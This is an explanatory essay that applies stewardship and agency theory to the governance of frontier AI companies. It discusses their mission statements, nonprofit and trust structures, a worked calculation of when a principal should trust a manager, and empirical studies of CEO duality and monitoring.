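# AI developers as stewards: what stewardship theory and the governance record show

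## What do AI developers claim when they present themselves as stewards?

Stewardship theory belongs to corporate governance, the field that studies who directs companies and who can hold those people to account. Management scholars developed it from about 1990 to explain why some managers work loyally for an organisation even when nobody watches them closely. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now ask the public for similar trust. Their leaders say the technology could do great harm, they should build it anyway, and they are doing so for everyone's benefit.

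The most relevant of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three claim to serve humanity, but their claims differ.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI's claim has the strongest wording. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty obliges a trustee to put the beneficiary's interests first. OpenAI's mission is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It expected to need a great deal of money, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of that broad benefit.

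Anthropic wrote its purpose into its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This is a more modest claim than OpenAI's, because a duty to balance these interests does not promise that humanity comes first.

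The equivalent sentence in Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* is "We want to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." It expresses a wish and binds nobody. Google DeepMind belongs to a conventional profit-making company, and its own executives lead the two councils that it says review its work.

Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its US tax filing for 2024. Gioino (2026) reported concern that the company would play down safety as it pursued profit. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's Charter already stated the mission without "safely", and so did its articles of incorporation, as critics of its restructuring quoted them in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* in April 2025. The new one-line mission also drops the older filing's phrase "unconstrained by a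 need to generate financial return" without replacing it. That is arguably the bigger loss, because the phrase dealt directly with money.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restates the company's mission without mentioning the fiduciary duty in its Charter. It also says that OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change. The Charter still stands, however. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt it, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

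### The problem of delegation

Suppose the owner of a bakery moves abroad and hires a manager to run it. The manager soon knows things she does not, such as which supplier overcharges and how early the shop really closes. He could buy overpriced flour from his cousin or go home at three. The owner can send an accountant to check the books, or tie the manager's pay to the profits. She can also look for someone who loves the bakery and trust him to run it. The accountant and the bonus cost money and will not prevent every abuse. Relying on trust avoids those expenses, but she could lose the bakery if she has misjudged him.

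The owner here is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf a manager is meant to act. In the textbook account of a large company, the principal is the shareholders, who have neither the time nor the knowledge to run the business.

The bakery's manager is the *agent*. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and hands over some authority to make decisions. Handing over that authority creates the problem. If the manager only had to follow a checklist, the owner could compare his work with the list.

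*Agency theory* is the view that managers' interests differ from those of the people they work for, so managers need monitoring and incentives. Jensen and Meckling reasoned that if both sides pursue their own advantage, the agent (the manager) will sometimes act against the principal (the employer). They divided the resulting cost into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on supervising the agent, such as an accountant's fee. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, as when a bakery's manager puts down a deposit that he forfeits if he cheats. The residual loss is what the principal still loses despite these measures. No arrangement can bring the total to zero. The usual remedies are monitoring, independent boards and performance pay, which together make up *agency governance*.

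A *steward*, by contrast, is a manager who puts the organisation's aims above his or her own. Jensen and Meckling opened their paper with a passage from 1776 in which Adam Smith used the word critically, comparing company directors to "the stewards of a rich man", who think small matters beneath their master's honour and so neglect them. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (Madison et al., 2017) describes modern stewards as employees who see the organisation as an extension of themselves and take on its goals, which the literature calls identification. They need not be selfless, because they get their satisfaction from the organisation's success and so largely serve themselves by working for it.

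*Stewardship theory* is the view that some managers, under stated conditions, are stewards in this sense and do best when trusted. *Stewardship governance* applies the theory through trust, shared information and participation in decisions. Advocates add that close monitoring can offend stewards and weaken the loyalty that made monitoring unnecessary. But Keay (2017), in *Stewardship Theory*, argued that a board should have to account for its decisions even if its members are stewards. He set aside the question of whom the board should account to, which is harder to answer for AI companies than whether it should account at all.

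### Loyalty to the company and loyalty to the public

When AI developers present themselves as stewards, they claim to be loyal to humanity. Stewardship theory describes stewards who are loyal to an organisation, so evidence of that loyalty is not evidence that developers are loyal to humanity.

A manager can be a perfect steward of her firm and still harm people outside it. Suppose the manager of a struggling chemical plant, who is honest, works nights and refuses bonuses, saves the plant by pouring its waste into the river. Her devotion to the firm harms the people downstream, whereas a lazier manager might have let the plant close. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) likewise describes the dangers of AI as externalities, meaning harms to people outside the company. In the worst case, one developer's mistake would threaten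 everyone, including people who never bought its products or its shares.

Some scholars define stewardship more broadly. Hernandez (2008), in *Promoting Stewardship Behavior in Organizations*, linked it to a sense of personal responsibility for the long-term wellbeing of "the organization and society". This is closer to what the AI companies claim. But the definition does not rank the two, so it gives little guidance when the organisation would gain from something that hurts society.

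The companies claim that humanity benefits through their own success. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy for good policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI's more recent *Our structure* describes an arrangement in which the company's mission and commercial success advance together. Perhaps they often do, since a careful developer that leads the field may well do more good than a careful but obscure one. But the argument also makes it easy for sincere people to fool themselves. A manager who identifies with the company and believes that what is good for it is good for humanity will see almost any commercial decision as public service.

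One passage of the Charter distinguishes loyalty to OpenAI from loyalty to humanity. In it, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Someone loyal only to OpenAI would find this promise very hard to keep, while someone loyal to humanity might be glad to keep it.

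So whom might the head of an AI company be serving? There are at least four candidates:

- **The shareholders.** They put up the money, and in an ordinary company they elect the directors.
- **The firm itself.** Keay points to *Salomon v Salomon*, a British case of 1897, which established that a company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. On this view a director can be loyal to the company without being the shareholders' agent, and this is the loyalty that stewardship theory describes.
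- **A charity's beneficiaries.** A charity controls OpenAI's business, and Not For Private Gain identifies the charity's beneficiaries as the public. State attorneys general can go to court on their behalf.
- **Humanity.** This is the principal that the companies name, and the only one of the four with no obvious way to complain.

Keay divides accountability into four stages: a board reports what it has done, explains why, answers questions about its reasons, and may then face consequences, up to dismissal. Humanity can read a company's reports and explanations, but it can question or dismiss a chief executive only through a government, a court or some other body that acts in its name. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Anthropic's trust as a "purpose trust", which its trustees run for a stated purpose and not for the benefit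 of particular people, so the trust does not straightforwardly fill this gap. Someone who claims to serve humanity therefore has a lot of freedom to decide what humanity wants.

### The assurances on offer

The developers do not rely on mission statements alone. They point to four devices.

*Nonprofit control* means a charity's board appoints and can remove the directors of a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation holds this power over OpenAI Group, which runs the business.

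A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs.

An *independent trust* gives power over a company to people with no financial stake in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove most of the company's directors. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it set up the trust because it thought public benefit corporation (PBC) status was insufficient by itself.

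A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind has one, though it has neither a controlling charity nor a trust.

Anthropic's trust is an example of what can be called a *mission guardian*, a person or body with no profit at stake and with power over the company to protect its public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar job but fits the description less well, because it has a lot of profit at stake. By OpenAI's own account, the charity owns 26% of OpenAI Group, a holding worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the prospect of those extra shares could tempt the charity to favour speed when the public needs caution. Both bodies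 fit awkwardly into a case for stewardship, because an independent overseer who can sack the directors is a remedy from agency theory. The overseer must also be trusted. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observed of OpenAI and Anthropic that, in the end, nobody controls the controlling board except the board itself, so the guardians would themselves have to be stewards of the public.

Scholars disagree about how much to expect from guardians. Weiss is sceptical in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, because guardians may hold the votes while investors and founders hold the money, computing power and knowledge, and a guardian who must choose between giving way and watching the company fail may give way. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more open to the idea, partly because charitable foundations have long owned ordinary businesses in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe. Most studies find that these businesses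 do about as well financially as their competitors. The evidence on their social record is more limited but leans in their favour. However, few of them faced anything like the sums or dangers involved in frontier AI.

### What would count as evidence

The useful evidence is what a company does when its public purpose conflicts with its own interest, such as when it must decide whether to delay a profitable model, turn down a contract or publish an embarrassing finding. When purpose and interest align, a steward of the firm and a steward of the public behave alike. Both would hire safety researchers and stop a chatbot from insulting customers, because that is good for business. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that a benefit corporation can treat its public purpose as a pretext while it pursues profit. An outsider could not detect this while the company's purpose and interest align.

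Weiss separates conflict problems, in which managers put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, in which they honestly fail to see or fix a danger. Either could lead to a harmful product, so the interpretation of even these cases depends on what the managers knew when they released the product.

Competition makes a developer's motives harder to judge. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that one developer's caution does little good if its rivals press ahead. A company that drops a safety promise may sincerely believe that the public is better off if it stays in the lead, but a company that only wants the revenue can give the same reason. One clue is whether the company named the conditions for dropping the promise in advance or only after keeping it became expensive.

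Sacrifices also vary in size. A manager who cared only for the firm might give up a little revenue in exchange for a good deal of favourable publicity. Publicity is a much weaker explanation for giving up a large share of revenue or months of lead over a rival.

Legal powers are the hardest evidence to interpret, because a power can go unused for many reasons. If a mission guardian has never overruled the managers, they may never have given it cause, or it may have lacked the information or courage to object.

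## When does stewardship theory say managers can be trusted without close monitoring?

A mission guardian may be right never to overrule the managers if they are stewards. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), by James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson, describes when that is likely, and most later work builds on it. In the paper, a manager chooses whether to behave as a self-interested agent or a loyal steward, and the choice depends partly on the manager's psychology and partly on the workplace. The principal, here the owner or the board, also chooses whether to monitor the manager or trust him.

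Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson listed conditions that make stewardship more likely. They did not weight the conditions or say how many must hold, so nobody can use the list to certify that a manager is a steward. Most of the examples below are set in an imaginary hospital.

### Conditions in the manager

Stewards are motivated by the work itself, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Agents work for rewards that someone else can measure and give them, such as pay or promotion. Torfing and Bentzen (2020), in *Does Stewardship Theory Provide a Viable Alternative to Control-Fixated Performance Management?*, give the example of a heart surgeon who enjoys using hard-won skill on something meaningful. They distinguish this from public service motivation, the wish to do good for others and for society. Intrinsic motivation alone is poor evidence of care for the public, because a researcher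 may love building powerful AI models for the fascination of the problem and give little thought to who might get hurt.

Stewards also identify with the organisation. Suppose the hospital's director reads a newspaper report about dirty wards. Because he takes it personally, he will probably work hard to get the wards clean, but he may also be slow to believe the report. Krzeminska and Zeyen (2016), in *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships*, criticise most research on stewardship for ignoring such drawbacks. They cite a rare exception by Sundaramurthy and Lewis, who suggested that stewardship can lead to groupthink and to growing commitment to a failing plan.

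The last psychological condition concerns power. Institutional power comes with a position, such as a boss's power to give orders, grant raises and threaten to fire people. Personal power comes from expertise, or from other people's respect and affection, and takes time to build. A senior nurse has it if doctors ask her about a dose even though she outranks none of them. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson expected people to act as stewards where they rely on personal power.

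### Conditions in the workplace

Involvement-oriented management puts stewardship governance into daily practice. A ward manager applies it when she shows the nurses the budget and asks them to redesign the rota, whereas a control-oriented manager would write the rota alone and check the timesheets. Involvement is supposed to make people feel competent and give them some choice over their work, but Madison et al. warn that a sociable, cooperative workplace can also let people get away with doing very little. Many people try less hard in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing.

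The two styles differ most in how they handle risk. According to Torfing and Bentzen, a manager who follows agency theory reduces risk with targets, measurement and corrective action, while one who follows stewardship theory absorbs it by building trust through dialogue and joint learning. For the nurses' rota, absorbing the risk might mean two weeks of confused shifts. When an AI developer takes the same approach to releasing a dangerous model, much of the risk falls on people outside the company, whom the 1997 model leaves out.

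A long time horizon helps because the benefits of trust take time to appear. The hospital's director takes a long view when he pays for nurses to train in a speciality that the hospital will need in five years. An owner who must report better figures by the end of the quarter has little reason to wait for the benefits of loyalty, and may prefer to cut costs.

The two remaining conditions are cultural, and Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson took them from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared attitudes across countries. In a collectivist culture, people put the group's goals above their own. Nurses act this way when they cover for a colleague with a sick child without keeping track of who owes whom a shift. Hofstede's surveys ranked the United States as the most individualist country he studied, which makes OpenAI and Anthropic less likely to meet this condition, though a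 company's culture can differ from its country's.

Culture may also affect whether stewardship lasts. An experiment and a survey summarised in the Journal of Management Studies examined why some employees keep acting as stewards while others gradually stop. Supervisors with a collectivist outlook admired stewardship more and were more willing to give status to employees who showed it. An employee who makes the same sacrifices for an individualist supervisor may get no thanks and may eventually stop making them.

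Power distance is how far people in a group accept that power is shared unequally. A junior doctor can tell the chief surgeon that he is about to operate on the wrong knee if power distance is low, but if it is high she keeps quiet, however much she cares about the patient and the hospital.

Researchers have tested parts of this list. For instance, *An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory* (Davis, Frankforter and colleagues, 2007) surveyed chief executives and directors at 100 listed US companies and identified three variables that predicted stewardship by the chief executive.

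### Two choices and four outcomes

A manager who meets every condition can still end up in a bad relationship, because the principal may not trust him. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson set out the possibilities in a two-by-two table, which looks like this in outline:

| | Principal chooses an agency relationship | Principal chooses a stewardship relationship |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager chooses an agency relationship** | Both sides expect self-interest. Controls keep the potential losses down. | The manager exploits the principal's trust. The principal is angry and feels betrayed. |
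| **Manager chooses a stewardship relationship** | The principal treats a loyal manager as a suspect. The manager is frustrated and feels betrayed. | Both sides work for the same ends. Potential performance is at its highest. |

When the principal and the manager both choose an agency relationship, neither is disappointed. The principal pays for audits and bonuses, which the manager expects, and losses stay limited. If they both choose stewardship instead, the principal saves most of that money and gets a manager who does more than any contract could specify.

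A frustrated steward is a loyal manager who is closely monitored anyway. Madison et al. describe how controls may narrow his attention to his own targets at the expense of helping colleagues, and how financial incentives may encourage him to seek his own gain. A principal who expects a manager to be self-interested can in this way make him so. Cribb found a likely case in New Zealand. One would expect people in voluntary organisations to care about their work without being monitored, but government agencies bought services from these organisations under contracts modelled on agency theory. Small organisations often found the reporting requirements onerous, and new ones, such as those serving refugee communities, could miss out on funding altogether.

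The betrayed principal has made the opposite mistake by trusting a manager who uses his information, his freedom and the principal's goodwill for himself. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson compared this to "turning the hen house over to the fox". The principal will probably impose strict controls afterwards, and the next manager will have to work under them even if he is a steward.

A manager who is a true steward most prefers that he and the principal both choose stewardship. If the principal is willing, they only need confidence in each other, which game theorists call an assurance game. An opportunistic manager does best by exploiting a principal who trusts him. The principal cannot tell which kind of manager she has, and an opportunist has a strong incentive to talk like a steward.

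### How sure does the principal have to be?

A small calculation shows how much confidence trust requires. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the 1997 paper. Suppose the principal's payoffs are as follows:

| | Manager is a steward | Manager is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal trusts** | 10 | −8 |
| **Principal monitors** | 3 | 4 |

Monitoring a steward yields a payoff of only 3 because the checks cost money and discourage him. Monitoring an opportunist yields 4, assuming it prevents the loss of 8.

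Let *p* be the probability that the manager is a steward. Trust then yields an average of 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8. Monitoring yields an average of 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − *p*. Trust is the better choice only if 18*p* − 8 > 4 − *p*, that is, if *p* exceeds 12/19, or about 63%.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. A principal who trusts an opportunist gets −8 instead of 4, so she is 12 worse off. If she monitors a steward, she gets 3 instead of 10, so she is 7 worse off. The threshold is therefore 12/(12 + 7), or 12/19.

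Suppose that betrayal causes a loss of 100 and everything else stays the same. Trusting an opportunist then leaves the principal 104 worse off than monitoring him, and the threshold rises to 104/111, about 94%. If betrayal causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises above 99%. It may therefore be sensible to trust a manager with a bakery but reckless to trust him with a technology that could do great harm, even though his character has not changed.

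The threshold for trust depends a good deal on the assumption that monitoring prevents the loss. If monitoring stops an opportunist only half the time, and each failure still means a loss of 100, the average payoff from monitoring him is −48 and the threshold falls from 94% to 52/59, about 88%. The lower threshold is hardly an argument for trust, because at 88% the principal loses about 3 on average whether she trusts or monitors. She would do better not to hand over the power at all, an option the two-by-two table leaves out. For an AI developer, that might mean delaying a model or not building it.

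The case for trust also depends on how badly monitoring affects a steward. If a monitored steward still delivered 9, the principal would lose only 1 by monitoring him by mistake, and with the original loss of 8 the threshold would be 12/13, about 92%. Torfing and Bentzen report that performance controls tend to weaken motivation when employees see them as controlling and as a sign of mistrust. Surgeons may not feel insulted when a nurse counts the swabs after an operation, since the count applies to everyone and its purpose is obvious. An AI company's managers might come to see outside safety tests in the same way, and the argument for not monitoring them closely would then be much weaker.

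The principal still needs an estimate of *p*. Krzeminska and Zeyen point out that motives are usually hidden and easy to disguise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all candidates for a job are stewards, and that every steward and four in five opportunists profess devotion to the mission. Professing devotion raises the chance that a candidate is a steward from 50% to only 56%, below both the 63% and the 94% threshold. If he instead makes a sacrifice that every steward but only one in ten opportunists would make, the chance rises to 91%. That is enough to trust him if betrayal would cause a loss of 8, but not if it would cause a loss of 100.

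Good evidence that someone can be trusted takes time to collect. Krzeminska and Zeyen describe Dialogue Social Enterprise, a German organisation that employs blind people to guide visitors through exhibitions held in darkness and licenses the idea to partners abroad. Its founder, Andreas Heinecke, calls himself "the worst salesman" because he tells potential partners the most unpleasant facts at the first meetings, so that only those who believe in the mission stay. Partners take an average of two years to go from first contact to a signed contract, and the organisation grew by roughly one exhibition a year in its first twenty years as a franchise. Few AI developers could recruit executives at that pace and keep up with their rivals. Picking people who resemble oneself is quicker, but Krzeminska and Zeyen cite research showing that it does not work.

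### Psychological ownership

The 1997 conditions describe who is likely to become a steward and where, but they do little to explain why anyone would guard something that belongs to somebody else. Hernandez's answer in *Stewardship* (2007) centres on psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. A nurse who talks about "my ward" feels that the ward belongs to her and that she is responsible for fixing its failures. This differs from identification, which would make her feel that she belongs to the hospital.

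People can have this feeling without owning shares. But many employees at AI companies do own shares, so when they defend the company, an outsider cannot easily tell whether they are motivated by a feeling of ownership or by their shares.

Hernandez bases stewardship on personal responsibility and adds that formal rules cannot create it, although an organisation's structures can help leaders encourage it. If she is right, no certificate of incorporation or independent trust can turn a company's managers into stewards, though it may protect managers who are already stewards. Her later article, *Toward an Understanding of the Psychology of Stewardship* (2012), refined the definition and again discussed both structural and psychological factors.

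She also thinks leaders pass on stewardship by example. People who cannot repay their predecessors tend to treat their successors the way they were treated, so one considerate generation of leaders may produce another. It is too early to tell whether this will happen at a company still run by its founders.

Hernandez extends a steward's duties to society. In her view, leaders have a fiduciary duty to the institution and its stockholders, and a moral but not fiduciary duty to customers, the community and other outsiders. That leaves the outsiders without a legal remedy when a leader balances these duties badly.

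Hernandez's own evidence gives a reason for caution about devoted employees. She proposed that three kinds of support from leaders encourage stewardship, largely by giving people moral courage, which she defines as a willingness to take risks for their principles. Relational support is concern, respect and fairness towards employees. Motivational support gives them confidence, resources and room to decide for themselves. Contextual support gives them a shared vision and a clear sense of how their work fits together. In her survey and experiment, relational and motivational support were associated with more moral courage, but contextual support had a direct negative effect on it, which she had not predicted.

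She suggested that people who feel they belong may leave it to others in the group to raise moral objections, a moral version of social loafing. She proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and her measure of contextual support covered vision and coordination, not belonging, so the link to belonging remains a conjecture. If it holds, an AI company that inspires great loyalty could hear fewer objections from its staff than a company whose staff see it as just a job.

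Psychological ownership can also make people territorial and reluctant to delegate. A founder who thinks of an AI company as "my organisation" may look after it carefully and still be especially unwilling to give up control when the public would be safer with somebody else in charge.

### Signs that an outsider could look for

Outsiders can observe how a company behaves, even though they cannot test its chief executive's personality. In *Agent and Stewardship Behavior*, Martin and Butler examined how agents and stewards lead firms to different outcomes, and argued for a way to measure where managers fall between the two. The table below applies the same idea to AI developers. Its entries are suggestions that nobody has validated as measures. Most concern loyalty to the company, and only the last row extends to people outside it. The signs that require a company to give something up deserve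 the most weight.

| Condition | Sign of stewardship at an AI company | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | Leaders take modest pay and little equity, or stay when a rival offers far more. | Leaders press for larger stakes, or leave soon after their shares become theirs to sell. |
| Identification with the organisation | Leaders publish the company's mistakes under their own names and stay to fix them. | Leaders blame former colleagues, or dismiss outside criticism without answering it. |
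| Power from expertise and respect | A safety researcher with no formal authority persuades leaders to postpone a release. | Executives overrule the specialists and give no technical reason. |
| Involvement-oriented management | Staff see safety test results before a release and have time to comment on them. | Leaders confine the results to a small circle, or use contracts to keep staff quiet. |
| Long time horizon | The company funds safety research that will bring in no revenue for years. | Leaders set release dates to beat a rival's launch or to impress investors. |
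| Collectivist culture | Teams share credit and computing power, and people who help other teams win promotion. | Star researchers negotiate private deals, and teams hoard computing power. |
| Low power distance | An employee who contradicts the chief executive gets an answer and keeps the job. | Employees raise concerns only anonymously or after they have left. |
| Psychological ownership | Employees pursue problems that nobody assigned to them, including harm to people who are not customers. | Each team treats such harm as another team's responsibility. |

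## Do managers in ordinary companies behave as the theory predicts?

Company accounts do not record motives, so the early tests of stewardship theory looked at something anyone can check, whether the chief executive also chairs the board. The board supervises the chief executive and can sack him. Agency theory predicts that shareholders lose if he also chairs the board, because he escapes supervision, while stewardship theory predicts that they gain, because a loyal manager with undivided authority can act quickly.

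### Chief executives who chair the board

Lex Donaldson and James Davis, who developed the 1997 model with David Schoorman, had already published a test of this kind in 1991, using returns to shareholders. Their results did not support agency theory and gave stewardship theory some support.

Boyd's *CEO duality and firm performance* (1995) examined whether each theory might be right in different industries. Boyd expected combining the roles of CEO and chair to help where resources were scarce or the industry was volatile or complex, because companies there may need to make decisions quickly. Across 192 firms in 12 industries, the size and direction of the effect depended on these conditions, which partly supported both theories.

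*CEO Duality and Firm Performance Revisited* (Mohammadi, Basir and Lööf, 2015) repeated the exercise with 11,474 Swedish firms, most of them private. Firms whose CEO also chaired the board later earned a return on assets about 2.7 percentage points higher, against an average of about 26%. The advantage was smaller in fast-growing industries, as Boyd had predicted, and in volatile ones, which he had not predicted. Frontier AI is both fast-growing and volatile. But 98% of the firms never changed their arrangement, so the study compares different firms and cannot show what happens when one firm combines or splits the roles.

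Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found little link between how a board is set up and how well the company performs. *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 54 studies of board composition and 31 of combining the chief executive and chair roles, and found little evidence that either had a systematic link with financial performance. *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues, 2026) pooled 139 studies of 45,889 firms and found that some correlations were statistically significant but all were too small to matter.

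The evidence from China is more mixed. Hu and Alon (2014), in *Are Chinese CEOs Stewards or Agents?*, studied 1,036 listed companies and found higher firm value where the chief executive also chaired the board or had served for longer. Independent directors weakened both links. But Peng, Mutlu and van Essen (2025), in *Meta-analysis on board independence and CEO duality*, pooled 84 Chinese studies and found that companies with more independent boards performed better, a link that grew stronger over time. They found no strong evidence that combining the roles of chief executive and chair does harm.

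An average effect near zero fits neither theory well. Combining the roles should hurt performance if most chief executives are opportunists and help if most are stewards. The average would be near zero if chief executives were a mixture of the two, or if combining the roles made no difference. Yu (2022), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, reviewed 314 studies and traced their conflicting results to differences in how researchers measured performance, designed their studies, chose their samples and dealt with cause and effect.

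Davis and colleagues tested the 1997 model more directly in their survey of 100 listed companies. They matched chief executives' answers with those of directors, so they did not have to take the chief executives' word for their own loyalty. The three predictors they found support the model's account of when a steward is likely to be in charge, but do not show whether a company does better by trusting one.

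### Trust and monitoring together

Madison et al. tested the theory's predictions in family firms. They posted surveys to 2,024 firms, which they had found mostly through business students, community forums and the press, and 192 replied. In 77 of these, the chief executive, a relative who worked there and an employee from outside the family all returned the survey. The average firm was 36 years old and had 64 employees.

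In this study, the chief executive was the principal and the "managers" were employees, including secretaries and a dental hygienist. The study measured agency governance by monitoring, incentive pay and whether the company had a board. It measured stewardship governance by how often family and non-family staff met, telephoned each other and socialised, including at company picnics. Frequent contact is only a rough measure of trust, since people can often socialise with colleagues they distrust.

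Chief executives rated their employees' behaviour and their firm's growth relative to competitors. Madison et al. then divided the firms into four groups by whether they were above or below average on each kind of governance. The scores below are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Agency governance | Stewardship governance | Firms | Self-serving behaviour | Steward behaviour | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
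| High | High | 18 | 2.15 | 5.65 | 5.43 |
| High | Low | 18 | 2.09 | 5.93 | 4.50 |
| Low | High | 19 | 2.74 | 5.12 | 4.79 |
| Low | Low | 22 | 1.92 | 5.93 | 4.57 |

Self-serving behaviour was highest where stewardship governance was high and monitoring was low, though even there it scored only 2.74 out of 7. Madison et al. suggest that frequent contact gives opportunists useful information and influence, and that weak monitoring lets them exploit it. This is the betrayed principal of the 1997 model.

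Self-serving behaviour was lowest, averaging 1.92, in firms with little of either kind of governance. The paper's abstract instead says it was lowest where both kinds were high. The differences among the three groups with the lowest averages were too small to rule out chance.

Firms where both kinds of governance were high performed best, and their lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant. This is the best evidence in this literature for combining trust with monitoring. However, Madison et al. surveyed each firm only once, so they could not tell whether governance improved performance or whether thriving firms could more easily afford boards, bonuses and picnics. The firms with high agency governance were also more likely to have a business plan and senior managers from outside the family. These differences cannot explain the whole result, because the two groups with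 high agency governance were similar in both, and only the group with more contact between staff did well.

The results for steward behaviour are much harder to trust, although one looks like good evidence that monitoring discourages stewards. After controlling for factors such as firm size and age, Madison et al. found that stewardship governance was associated with more steward behaviour (β = 0.31) and agency governance with less (β = −0.30). The second figure means that a firm one standard deviation higher on agency governance scored 0.30 standard deviations lower on steward behaviour.

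But in the table's averages, steward behaviour was lowest, at 5.12, in the group where the theory expects it to be highest. Madison et al. suggest that stewards in this group felt betrayed by a high level of agency governance, but the group had a low level of it. The paper also reports a correlation of +0.69 between self-serving and steward behaviour, which, taken literally, means that firms with more self-serving behaviour also tended to have more steward behaviour.

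A simple explanation would be that the calculations behind the correlations and the β figures scored steward behaviour backwards. Reversing the scores would make the correlation −0.69, which makes sense, and the β figures would agree with the table. It would also turn −0.30 into +0.30, so that monitoring went with *more* steward behaviour. This is an inference from the published numbers. Madison et al. do not discuss it, and only their data could settle it. Until then, the −0.30 is poor evidence that monitoring harms stewards. The problem does not affect the findings on self-serving behaviour and performance, which do not use that scale.

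### What monitoring does to stewards

Better evidence comes from a call centre. In *Principles and Principals*, Schepers, Falk and colleagues (2012) surveyed 262 employees who dealt with customers of a medical equipment manufacturer in Europe. The employees reported how responsible they felt for customers' welfare and how much managers controlled them through goals, monitoring and rewards. Six months later, 32 supervisors rated the same employees on required tasks, such as answering calls within three rings, and on extra effort, such as spotting a customer's problem without being asked.

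Employees who felt more responsible for customers made much more extra effort (0.47 on the same standardised scale) and were slightly better at required tasks (0.18). Control had a larger effect on required tasks (0.38) and no detectable effect on extra effort. As control increased, the benefit of feeling responsible shrank, by 0.13 for required tasks and 0.16 for extra effort. Schepers and colleagues had expected this for extra effort, but they had expected control to increase the benefit for required tasks.

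These figures allow a rough estimate of how monitoring affects a steward's work. If control rises by one standard deviation, an employee whose sense of responsibility is one standard deviation above average puts in about 0.10 standard deviations less extra effort (0.06 − 0.16), but her performance of required tasks rises by about 0.25 (0.38 − 0.13). The loss in this call centre was small and the gain useful, which weakens the case for trusting anyone without checks.

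The effect of control also depended on the people involved. When employees saw their supervisor as charismatic, control did not weaken the positive effect of responsibility on extra effort. When employees were confident in their own abilities, control did not weaken the positive effect on required tasks. So conflict between control and stewardship may be avoidable, but the researchers looked for these exceptions only after they had found the conflict.

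In a second survey, of 234 employees at a car manufacturer, people felt more responsible for customers when they and their teams had more autonomy. This fits the 1997 model's emphasis on involvement, but the employees themselves reported both their autonomy and their sense of responsibility.

### Criticisms and replies

Stewardship theory can easily become circular. A supporter can call a powerful chief executive a steward if the company prospers, or say he was an agent all along if it fails. The studies of combined roles are open to this problem because they infer motives from financial results.

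The remedy is to measure stewardship separately from its supposed effects, as Schepers and colleagues did by measuring it six months earlier. It also helps to say beforehand which theory should apply where. Obermann, Velte and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Mutualistic symbiosis?* that the choice depends on whether managers share the company's goals and think their pay and supervision are fair, and turned this into six hypotheses for others to test.

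Madison et al. acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of steward behaviour, and that researchers have used stand-ins as different as altruism, identification with the firm and attitudes to the natural environment. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

Much of the evidence also consists of people's opinions of themselves or those close to them. The family-firm study measured steward behaviour partly by asking chief executives how true it was that leadership makes everyone feel like "part of the family", so they were in effect rating themselves. The stronger studies divide the questions between people on different sides of the relationship, and Hernandez added a controlled experiment to her survey. An experiment can separate cause from effect, but it cannot easily reproduce years of loyalty or the temptation of a large fortune.

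Selection is a more serious difficulty in applying the theory. Jayaraman (2021), in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*, examined companies that made their chief executive chair of the board after directors had learned privately how good he was. Their accounting performance did not decline afterwards compared with similar companies. This is encouraging about executives who have already proved themselves to a board, but it is little evidence about executives in general. In industries whose firms closely resemble one another, share returns also began to fall behind two years after the change, a sign that these executives might become entrenched.

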